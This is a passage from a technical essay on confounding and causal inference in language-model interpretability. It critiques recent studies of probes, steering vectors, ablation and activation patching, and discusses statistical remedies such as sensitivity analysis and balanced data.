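If the two attributes always coincide, one of these averages is missing for every $n$. Matching finds no pairs, and the texts that reweighting would need to upweight don't exist. A regression on both attributes has two identical predictors and therefore no unique solution, and erasing the nuisance also erases the concept. Positivity fails completely, and collecting more texts from the same sources doesn't help.

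If only one of the four combinations of concept and nuisance is missing, regression on both attributes still gives an estimate. It does so by assuming that the nuisance has the same effect on activations with and without the concept, which can't be tested with the data.

Having very little overlap between groups on a confounder is almost as bad as having none. In the brain-scan study by Weber and colleagues, grip strength alone identified a person's sex with 94.7 percent accuracy, slightly better than all the brain scans combined. Because there were so few men and women of similar strength to compare, correcting for either variable was bound to remove much of the other.

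The remedy is to collect or write the missing texts, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness and refusal and Devbunova did for context and format. For reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues recommend new benchmarks in which all three kinds of problem have the same layout, number of options and vocabulary. They also suggest probing for different types of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA.

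### Cleaning the steering vector itself

A method from October 2026 tries to remove confounders that nobody has labeled. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start with texts for several concepts. For a target concept $t$, they take the displacement $\delta_t$ of its average activation from the mean of all the concepts' averages. They then measure how widely each concept's activations scatter around that common mean, which gives a matrix $S_c$ for each concept $c$, and compute

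$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{c \neq t} S_c$$

Directions have large values in $A_t$ when the target concept's activations scatter much more along them than the other concepts' activations do. The method keeps a limited number of these directions, projects $\delta_t$ onto them and steers with the projection. The constant $r$ sets how strongly the method penalizes scatter in the other concepts.

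To test it, they took ten concepts and drew about 90 percent of the examples from one of five groups of topics. The unprojected vector's steering score fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306, a 46 percent drop on a scale from 0 to 2. The projected vector scored 0.543, 88 percent of its score on balanced data. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.071, compared with 0.849 for the unprojected vector. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction explicitly gave a steering score of 0.583. The method also beat six other steering methods on four benchmarks in each of three language models, although prompting the model for the concept worked even better on the benchmark used for the topic test.

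The topic test is encouraging but covers a favorable case, because topics can also vary within the other concepts. Suppose there are ten concepts, $r = 1$, and a nuisance attribute has its own direction of length one. If the nuisance is present in 90 percent of the target's texts and half of the others', its value in $A_t$ is about −0.03, and the method will tend to discard it. If it is present in 90 percent of the target's texts and none of the others', its value is about 0.74, compared with 0.80 for a concept present in all of the target's texts and none of the others'. The method would therefore keep a nuisance that occurs only with the target, for the same reason that it keeps the target. The method doesn't require nuisance labels, but it still requires texts that have the nuisance without the concept.

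### Confounders nobody measured

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong any remaining confounder would have to be to explain the result. In the classic example, from 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the suggestion that some unknown trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. If smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to account for the whole difference, and nobody could name a plausible trait that met this condition.

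The equivalent for a probe is simple in the additive model. An unmeasured attribute $U$ contributes to the gap between the two classes' average scores by

$$\left[P(U=1 \mid T=1) - P(U=1 \mid T=0)\right] \times s(a_U)$$

If an unmeasured attribute $U$ occurs in 90 percent of one class and 10 percent of the other, it would have to shift the score by 1.25 times the observed gap to explain the whole gap. Researchers can use attributes they have measured to judge whether such a shift is plausible. For Klein's most accurate service probes, changing the food sentiment moved the score by 0.69 times the gap on balanced texts. When food and service sentiment agree in 90 percent of texts, this adds $0.8 \times 0.69 = 0.55$ to a gap of 1, so food sentiment accounts for about a third of the total. An unmeasured attribute of similar strength could account for as much.

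Sahoo and colleagues do not report a sensitivity analysis, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied one to a probe. It would be most useful for texts from a single source, where it is hard to think of an unmeasured attribute that differs sharply between the classes. Cornfield's argument worked because people found it hard to believe in a trait nine times as common among smokers. When each class comes from its own dataset, large differences are easy to believe, because subject matter or vocabulary may differ almost completely. Such an attribute would need to shift the score by only about the size of the gap between the classes to explain the whole gap.

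## Does steering remove the need for randomization?

Steering removes the need to randomize prompts, because the researcher decides when to add the vector and can run every prompt both with and without it. Nothing about a prompt can then influence whether it gets the treatment. But the vector still comes from collected texts whose properties nobody assigned, which is the problem the corrections in the previous section address. Adding the vector to a model's activations does not undo the confounding in those texts.

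### Running every prompt twice

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the impossibility of observing both potential outcomes for the same person or object. Holland pointed out that flicking a light switch and seeing what happens seems to avoid this problem, but it relies on two assumptions: that it doesn't matter when one observes the room with the switch off, and that doing so doesn't affect what happens when one turns it on. If the light had been flickering all evening, the first assumption would fail.

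A language model meets these assumptions about as well as anything can. Its weights stay the same between runs, and one run does not affect the next. If the model always picks the most probable token, running a prompt once with steering and once without therefore shows both potential outcomes, apart from small rounding differences.

The estimand is the average change in a chosen output measure $Y$ over a stated set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

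$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y(x_i, \alpha v) - Y(x_i, 0)\right]$$

The average effect of adding $\alpha v$ at a given layer and set of token positions is the mean, across prompts, of the difference between the outcome with steering and the outcome without it. A researcher can run the model both ways on every prompt and observe each difference. Exchangeability holds because the treated and untreated prompts are the same, and steering only a random half of them would make the estimate less precise. The researcher can also see which prompts the vector affected in the wrong direction, whereas a drug trial usually can't show which patients the drug harmed.

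Chatbots usually draw each token at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a model refuses a request in 30 percent of runs without the steering vector and in 60 percent with it. With enough runs, one can estimate this difference as precisely as one likes, but one cannot tell how many individual answers the vector changed. It may have turned 30 percent of all answers into refusals and left the rest alone, or it may have turned 60 percent into refusals while reversing all of the original refusals.

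*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) pairs the two runs by giving them the same random noise. A model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. Adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to every logit and picking the token with the largest total selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. Reusing the noise in the steered run then gives one answer to what the model would have written if steered. If refusal were a single choice between two tokens, this pairing would always give the figure of 30 percent. Other sampling procedures produce the same probabilities but pair the runs differently, so the choice of procedure affects the number of changed answers but not the average effect. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly by precedent. Their pairing is still useful for finding side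 effects. In their experiments, interventions on gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

### A known vector with unknown contents

Suppose the target concept and a nuisance attribute agree in 90 percent of the texts used to build the vector. By the derivation in the second section, the difference of means is $v = a_T + 0.8a_N$. If the output measure is a linear function of the activation with weights $g$, steering changes it by

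$$\alpha\,(g \cdot a_T + 0.8\, g \cdot a_N)$$

Now suppose the output does not depend on the target, so $g \cdot a_T = 0$, and $g \cdot a_N = 1$. Steering still has an effect of $0.8\alpha$. The within-prompt comparison measures this effect correctly, and randomly assigning the prompts would give the same number on average. Attributing the effect to the target concept would be a mistake. The mixture can also hide a real effect. If $g \cdot a_T = 1$ and $g \cdot a_N = -1.25$, the two parts cancel and steering appears to do nothing.

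A randomized trial of a pill with two active ingredients has the same limitation, since it can show that the pill works but not which ingredient is responsible. In the terms of the first section, consistency holds for the treatment "add $\alpha v$", which has only one version. It may fail for "make the model more honest", because each way of building an honesty vector is a different version of that treatment. Consistency failed in the same way for the edited medical questions of Yang and colleagues.

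The mixture is easy to see in an image generator. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age vector computed from examples where the old people were mostly men. Steering with it changed both the age and the gender of the people in the pictures.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a language-model steering vector into components. The vector was the difference between mean activations on answers to medical research questions and on answers to general instructions. They split it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few component directions. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the components they kept steered the model toward cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To compare the components with the whole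 vector, they steered the answers to 128 general instructions and had another model name the main concept added to each answer. Depending on the model and layer, the average similarity between these names was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for the components. They also applied the same filter to randomly chosen difference vectors and found that part of the improvement came from how they had filtered the components.

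A vector can also be consistent but have a misleading name. Hiramatsu and colleagues built another vector from unsafe and safe answers, and in one layer it scored 0.50, above the average of its own components. It turned out to represent cyberattacks rather than unsafe content in general.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a case in which the unintended ingredient seems to account for the entire effect. Llama 3.2 1B had to say whether a second statement follows from a first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). It answered "entailment" almost regardless of the problem and got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the activations on problems the model got right and those it got wrong. When they added the vector only on the types of problem the model had been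 failing, accuracy on these rose to 100 percent, as if they had repaired the model's reasoning.

But the model's success depended almost entirely on which label was correct, so the vector could just be shifting the choice of label. Yuan and Vlachos tested this by adding the vector on 500 entailment problems, a type the model had been solving with 99.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4 percent, and all 298 errors were answers of "contradiction". Adding a constant to that label's logit worked as well as the vector on the original task and gave identical accuracy on three other reasoning tests. The vector had its full effect when they added it only at the final label, and no effect when they added it only during the written reasoning before it.

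As one remedy, they suggest balancing successes and failures within each label. That would be impossible for this model, because it answered no contradictions correctly. Positivity fails here, as it did for the three kinds of reasoning in the previous section. They also suggest removing the part of the vector that lies along the labels' output directions and rewriting problems so that the labels swap, neither of which requires correctly answered contradictions.

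### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector from perfectly balanced texts may not be the only one that produces its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many others would produce the same effect, so researchers cannot tell from behavior which one represents the concept. They call two vectors equivalent if they give the same outputs for every prompt at every strength, and they count multiples of a vector as the same direction.

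Their proof makes three assumptions. The outputs change smoothly with the activation, the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and steering can affect the output at all. For small changes, the logits $o$ are then approximately

$$o(x, v) \approx o(x, 0) + \alpha J(x)\,v$$

where the matrix $J(x)$, the Jacobian, contains the slope of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose there is a direction $v_0$ that does not affect the logits, so that $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$. Then $v + \beta v_0$ has the same effect as $v$ for every number $\beta$, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

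The algebra is correct, but the three assumptions do not guarantee that any such $v_0$ exists. A model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand activation coordinates, so every direction could affect at least one logit. The Jacobian also differs between prompts, and $v_0$ must have no effect on the logits for any prompt. For example, many models rescale the last layer's activation to a standard length before computing the logits, so lengthening that activation does not change them. But lengthening it means moving along the activation's own direction, which is different for every prompt.

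Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most directions have no effect, but they base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. Activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions in any network. Steering along a direction in which activations vary little may also still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify that the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

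Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector of length one, perpendicular to the steering vector $v$, and used classifiers to score the steered text for the trait. On average, the scores differed from those with $v$ alone by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. However, if $v$ is much longer than one, as a difference of means may well be, adding such a short vector would have made little difference anyway. In a later test on new prompts, truthfulness and agreeableness scores differed by about 0.7 standard deviations even on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but more noise would increase the standard deviation and so make the standardized difference smaller.

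Their appendix compares the logits directly, using perpendicular vectors as long as $v$. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9, so the outputs were clearly not the same. The paper emphasizes that replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length moved the logits further, by 57.8. The ratio of 40.9 to 57.8 is 0.71, which is almost exactly what one would expect if all directions affected the logits equally. The replacement changes the activation by the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either, and $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 for all five traits in Qwen. In Llama it was 0.47 to 0.68, so some directions there do seem to affect the logits less than others.

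A weaker form of the conclusion holds even without ignored directions. If the outcome is a single linear score with weights $g$, then every vector $v'$ with $g \cdot v' = g \cdot v$ has the same effect on it as $v$. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, that equation leaves 4,095 dimensions free. Most steering studies report one or a few such scores, so their results are compatible with many different vectors. The eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found also suggest this.

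Each additional independent measurement removes one dimension from the set of equivalent vectors, so researchers can narrow the set by scoring more traits, comparing all the logits, or using more varied prompts. Even a unique vector could mix the target with the nuisance, because $a_T + 0.8a_N$ could be the only vector with its exact effects. To separate the two, researchers need texts in which the target changes and the nuisance does not, as in the previous section. They can replace some of the data with stronger assumptions, such as that each pair of texts differs in only a few concepts. Mueller and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a smaller set of equivalent solutions usually requires stronger assumptions. Someone who only wants to control a model's behavior may not need a unique vector.

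### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can also produce activations that no prompt would produce, and the effect may then depend on computations that the network never normally performs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common types of intervention, including one that uses mean differences, shifted activations away from their natural distribution. They also built a small network to show why this matters. Its activations have four coordinates, and one unit in the next layer computes

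$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The unit outputs zero for all four. The difference of means between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network predict class A. Steering appears to work as expected, but it works through a unit that plays no part in how the network normally recognizes class A.

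Some studies check for this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its steered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, which it describes as within natural variation. That rules out gross distortion, but the steered activation in Grant and colleagues' small network would pass the same kind of check, because it is more similar in direction to the original than any two natural activations are to each other, and its length is within the natural range. Checking which units become active would reveal the problem.

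Moving an activation outside its normal range isn't always harmful. If later layers don't use the abnormal part of the activation, it cannot affect the output. However, Grant and colleagues warn that a change with no visible effect in one context may alter the output in another, so a researcher would have to test many contexts to be confident that the change is harmless.

Intermediate strengths can also cause trouble, because half of a steering vector doesn't necessarily produce half of the change in a concept. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines activations from which a model predicts numbers that follow a bell curve. Steering from a curve centered on 300 toward one centered on 700 should pass through a similar curve centered on 500. But the natural activations lie along a bent path, and steering follows a straight line between its ends. When the steered predictions center on 500, they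 are much too spread out.

### Choosing the settings and scoring the answers

Researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the one that works best. If they choose it on the test prompts, the reported effect will usually be too large for new prompts. If none of 100 settings has any effect on average and their errors are independent, the best one will still appear to have an effect of about 2.5 standard errors. Real settings share prompts, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is usually smaller. The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and report its effect on another. For example, in one experiment Hiramatsu and colleagues used 20 percent of a benchmark to choose between several candidate directions and the other 80 percent to measure the result.

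Measuring the outcome can introduce bias even when the comparison is perfect. In medicine, *detection bias* occurs when knowing who received a treatment affects how patients or doctors determine the outcome. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, give the example of a randomized trial of face masks in which participants reported their own symptoms. People wearing masks may have felt protected and been less likely to attribute a cough to an infection. Part of the apparent benefit could then come from the reporting, which randomization does not prevent.

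In steering studies, another language model often scores the answers, and strong steering can damage their text. In the study by Hiramatsu and colleagues, one of the "concepts" that the model identified in steered answers was repetitive gibberish. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed how damaged text can affect a judge, although it did not study steering. The researchers had models judge whether each of 3,822 answers to questions that invited a stereotype favored one of two people, before and after adding typos to 30 percent of the words. With the typos, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict from neutral to biased 240 times and from biased to neutral only twice. GPT-5.4 made 30 changes in one direction and 24 in the other, a difference consistent with chance.

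With a judge like Llama, a steering vector that only garbled the text could appear to make a model more prejudiced. A stronger judge reduces this risk. Measuring the probability of a particular next token requires no judge, much as death from any cause is the one outcome that Núñez and Matthews consider immune to detection bias. But that probability reveals much less about a long answer than a judge's rating does.

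Finally, an average effect applies to the prompts used to compute it. Steering by Yuan and Vlachos raised accuracy by 100 percentage points on contradictions and lowered it by 59 points on entailments. By these figures, it would improve overall accuracy only if contradictions made up more than about 37 percent of the problems. If a study reports its effects separately for each type of prompt, other people can reweight them to match the prompts they expect, as long as the study included those types.

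## If steering changes behavior, has the concept been found?

Researchers tend to name steering vectors after the behavior they change, so a vector that makes a model call arguments valid becomes its "validity direction". Experiments on logic and arithmetic show how these names can be misleading.

### Control over a different judgment

A syllogism is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. People and language models both accept arguments more readily when the conclusion is plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies this bias with 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 combinations of premises, each with plausible and implausible conclusions. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly labeled every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 percent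 of those with an implausible one.

The researchers computed a validity vector from this task and a plausibility vector from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false. In some late layers, each vector could flip nearly all the judgments in its own task. In some of those layers, each vector also flipped many judgments in the other task. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 across the two main models. The validity vector was much less similar to vectors from two control tasks, one about harmful requests and one about which of two words names the broader category.

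Part of the overlap may come from how Bertolazzi and colleagues built the vectors. They grouped activations by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, which restored a correlation their balanced dataset had removed. The accuracies they report imply that about 70 percent of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35 percent of those it called invalid. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias shrank greatly when the models reasoned in writing first, but the vectors stayed about as similar.

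Another possibility is that both vectors push toward an affirmative answer, "valid" in one task and "true" in the other. Neither control task has an affirmative answer, so the controls can't rule this out. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, the vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning turned out to shift the model's choice of label in much the same way.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the models' training, because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises. They have not tested this. If they are right, the confounding is in the training texts, and no choice of texts for the probe can remove it.

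In the arithmetic case, the subspace that changes the models' answers seems to contain nothing about arithmetic truth. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 study of three language models that checked arithmetic, used *distributed alignment search*, which optimizes a direction or subspace until patching it has a chosen effect on the output. The search found a subspace that could turn the models' wrong answers into right ones, as a representation of arithmetic truth would. On new examples, however, a probe could read the model's own answer from the subspace perfectly but the correct answer no better than chance.

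If a question has only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right. Steering along a subspace that stores the model's answer can therefore correct every mistake, even if the subspace contains no arithmetic. The two probe results also imply that the models' answers on those examples were unrelated to the truth, since otherwise the answers would have helped to predict it. Written reasoning improved the models' answers, but by bypassing the subspace.

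### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant pathways

Steering and patching test whether changing one part of the activations is enough to change the behavior (*sufficiency*). Ablation tests whether the behavior depends on that part (*necessity*). Some studies test both. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests subspaces in Llama models by ablating them and by isolating them.

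Both kinds of test can mislead when a behavior is *overdetermined*, meaning that several pathways can each produce it. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever pathway A or pathway B is active, and harmful requests activate both:

| Intervention | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Answers |
| Switch A off | Refuses | Answers |
| Switch B off | Refuses | Answers |
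| Switch both off | Answers | Answers |
| Switch A on | Refuses | Refuses |
| Switch B on | Refuses | Refuses |

Suppose a model has two pathways that together account for every refusal, and either is enough to produce one. Ablating only one has no effect, so an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Switching on either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so a successful patch doesn't prove that a component is the only one responsible.

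The table would look the same if B were a backup that became active only when A failed. In that case, A alone would produce the behavior in normal runs, which a researcher could discover by recording B's activity without intervening. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence of this kind of compensation, called the "hydra effect", in real language models. The paper recommends more targeted interventions to address overdetermination. Ablating components in pairs would expose the redundancy in the table, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), which form 10,296 pairs.

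An ablation can also fail because it removes only one form of the information. BERT, for example, might have kept using part-of-speech information that was encoded nonlinearly after researchers removed what linear probes could detect.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can even succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

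$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is zero for every input. When $x = 1$, patching in the activation from $x' = 5$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden activation to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same output that replacing the signal would give. But the patch leaves the third unit unchanged and instead uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

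Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given text like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced this prediction to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to pick the other name.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream. The layer 8 MLP is a block of units that earlier work had found to contribute little. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output. They then patched each direction between texts in which the two names had swapped places. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model favored the wrong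 name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching a single direction inside it greatly weakened it. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers to 768 before passing them on, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the part that cannot influence the output by itself was removed.

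Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that even the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network fails the test for an illusion. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

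Their calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length one. When the vector is rescaled to length one, it gives 5, so the signal-carrying unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part reduces both vectors to that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in the three-unit network, though it can still be informative in GPT-2, where many directions affect the output.

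Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed at most 4.2 percent of the model's predictions. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the signal, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the prediction on its own.

The disagreement is partly about words. Wu and colleagues reasonably regard a pathway that a patch can activate as a real fact about the network. Whether GPT-2 normally sends the signal through this MLP is a separate question, and the result for the whole MLP is evidence that it doesn't. Two real signals inside the MLP could be canceling out, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect similar directions to exist in every MLP that sits between communicating components. The two sides can't be far apart, since Atticus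 Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

A difference of means avoids this version of the problem. A dormant direction $d$ has the same average in both classes, so

$$d \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$$

and the steering vector has no component along it. Optimized directions have no such protection. Even a difference of means can activate unused units in a nonlinear network, as Grant and colleagues showed with the small network described in the previous section. For distributed alignment search, they propose a training penalty on activations that leave the natural range, and they report that it reduced this problem without loss of accuracy on the behavior.

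### Directions that are easy to read but hard to steer with

Reading a concept accurately from a model's activations doesn't guarantee control over the model's behavior. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, which suggested that the activations contained information the model didn't use in its responses.

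The researchers tried to correct the 79 misses by steering with the difference between average activations on detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. They also tried setting 20 hazard-related sparse-autoencoder features to their typical values for detected hazards, which changed no answers.

The gap between what the model represents and what it does may be smaller than it looks, because hazard is confounded with who wrote the case. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real patient messages that made up the other half. Knowing only which half a case came from is enough to separate hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from differences between the physician's and patients'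 writing, which wouldn't help correct a diagnosis. The steering vector also had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases, so the experiment didn't directly test whether that more readable direction could steer the model.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested the probe's own direction at different points in training. The study used six sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies from throughout training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight points on four kinds of task. By training step 1,000, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answers were then barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.524, which eventually rose to 0.909.

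In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training checkpoint, steering along the probe direction had an effect within the range that random directions of the same length produced. Four of the five exceptions made the answers worse, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only clear improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

The steering results hardly show representations becoming causal, although the paper's subtitle says that they become readable before they become causal. Xun concludes that the models increasingly store the information along this direction without using it. The evidence for that is limited, because the results for the study's two preregistered hypotheses about timing were indeterminate and, for the two largest models, the typical effect of a random direction was larger than any effect the study found.

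The choice of direction may matter too. Xun used logistic regression to find directions. In Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments, directions found this way steered much less effectively than difference-of-means directions. So it is unclear whether these models had no usable direction or logistic regression failed to find one.

### What predicts whether steering will work

Steering works much better for some behaviors than for others, and researchers have tried to predict which from the activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were further apart along the steering vector. Vectors built with seven types of prompt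 pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviors, which again suggests that many vectors can have a similar effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$S = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-}$$

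where $v$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variance of the activations within the two classes. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer as the steering strength increased. Within individual models, the correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.82. It was still 0.74 across all models after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

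To explain this, they generated artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction, so they suggest that steering works when the vector has recovered the true direction. They also acknowledge that an unknown third variable might cause both good recovery and strong steering. If the vectors keep their natural lengths, length is an obvious possible explanation for the link between the ratio and steerability. A longer vector has a higher ratio, other things being equal, and moves the output further at each steering strength.

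The artificial data have no confounding, because their other features vary independently of the concept. In the additive model from the second section, with perpendicular vectors of length one, confounding raises the ratio. When the nuisance attribute agrees with the target in 90 percent of texts instead of half, $\lVert v \rVert^2$ rises from 1 to 1.64 and the variance within each class falls. But the cosine similarity between $v$ and the target direction falls from 1 to 0.78. A high ratio may therefore be a useful sign that a vector will change behavior, but it is not evidence that the vector isolates the named concept.

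### Does the meaning matter if the method works?

A developer who wants a model to reason better may not care what a vector represents, just as people took aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favors the pragmatic view that an explanation is a model that helps people predict, manipulate and control a system. On this view, the vector's label matters little if the method works well, and researchers should test the method on a task that resembles the intended use, measure benefits and side effects, and compare it with simpler methods such as prompting.

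In the syllogism study, Bertolazzi and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task. One task presents a whole argument and the other a single statement, so the vector must include many differences besides validity, such as prompt length. Yet steering Qwen2.5-32B with it shrank the average accuracy gap between arguments whose plausibility matched their validity and those whose plausibility didn't. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 7, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. Someone who only wanted fairer judgments of arguments like these could reasonably use the vector.

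Explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make different predictions about new data, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues. Suppose two probes are tested on texts where the target $T$ and the nuisance $N$ agree 90 percent of the time. One scores a text as $1.64\,T$ and the other as $T + 0.8N$, so the average gap between classes is 1.64 for both. If the agreement rate in use falls to 10 percent, the gap stays at 1.64 for the first probe but drops to $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ for the second. The same problem affects steering when several vectors have the same effect on the outputs a study measured, as the previous section discussed.

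Experiments can partly answer whether causal knowledge helps in practice. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after irrelevant changes to its prompts. They used five tasks with two changes each. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell within a given range, and the changes were using another currency and adding typos. For each task, they used distributed alignment search to locate variables from a proposed account of how the model solves it.

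The paper's best method copies the value of a located variable from the new prompt into runs on prompts that the model answered correctly, then checks whether the outputs change as they should. It made the best predictions in 8 of the 10 conditions, and its average AUROC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

That comparison changes both the method and the part of the network examined. A fairer test of location uses the same kind of probe on the located variables and on the prompt's last token, a common default. On the original price questions, both probes had an AUROC of 0.955. After the currency change, the probe on the located variables scored 0.693 and the last-token probe 0.627. Over all ten conditions, AUROC averaged about 0.07 higher for the located variables, with clear gains in six conditions and almost no difference in the other four.

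These results suggest that causal information helps predict which findings carry over, although the advantage varies and prediction doesn't always require identification. Huang and colleagues found little benefit on the original MMLU questions, which range from law to algebra, and researchers know little about how the model solves them. Some early-layer variables also had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them successfully whether or not its final answer is right.

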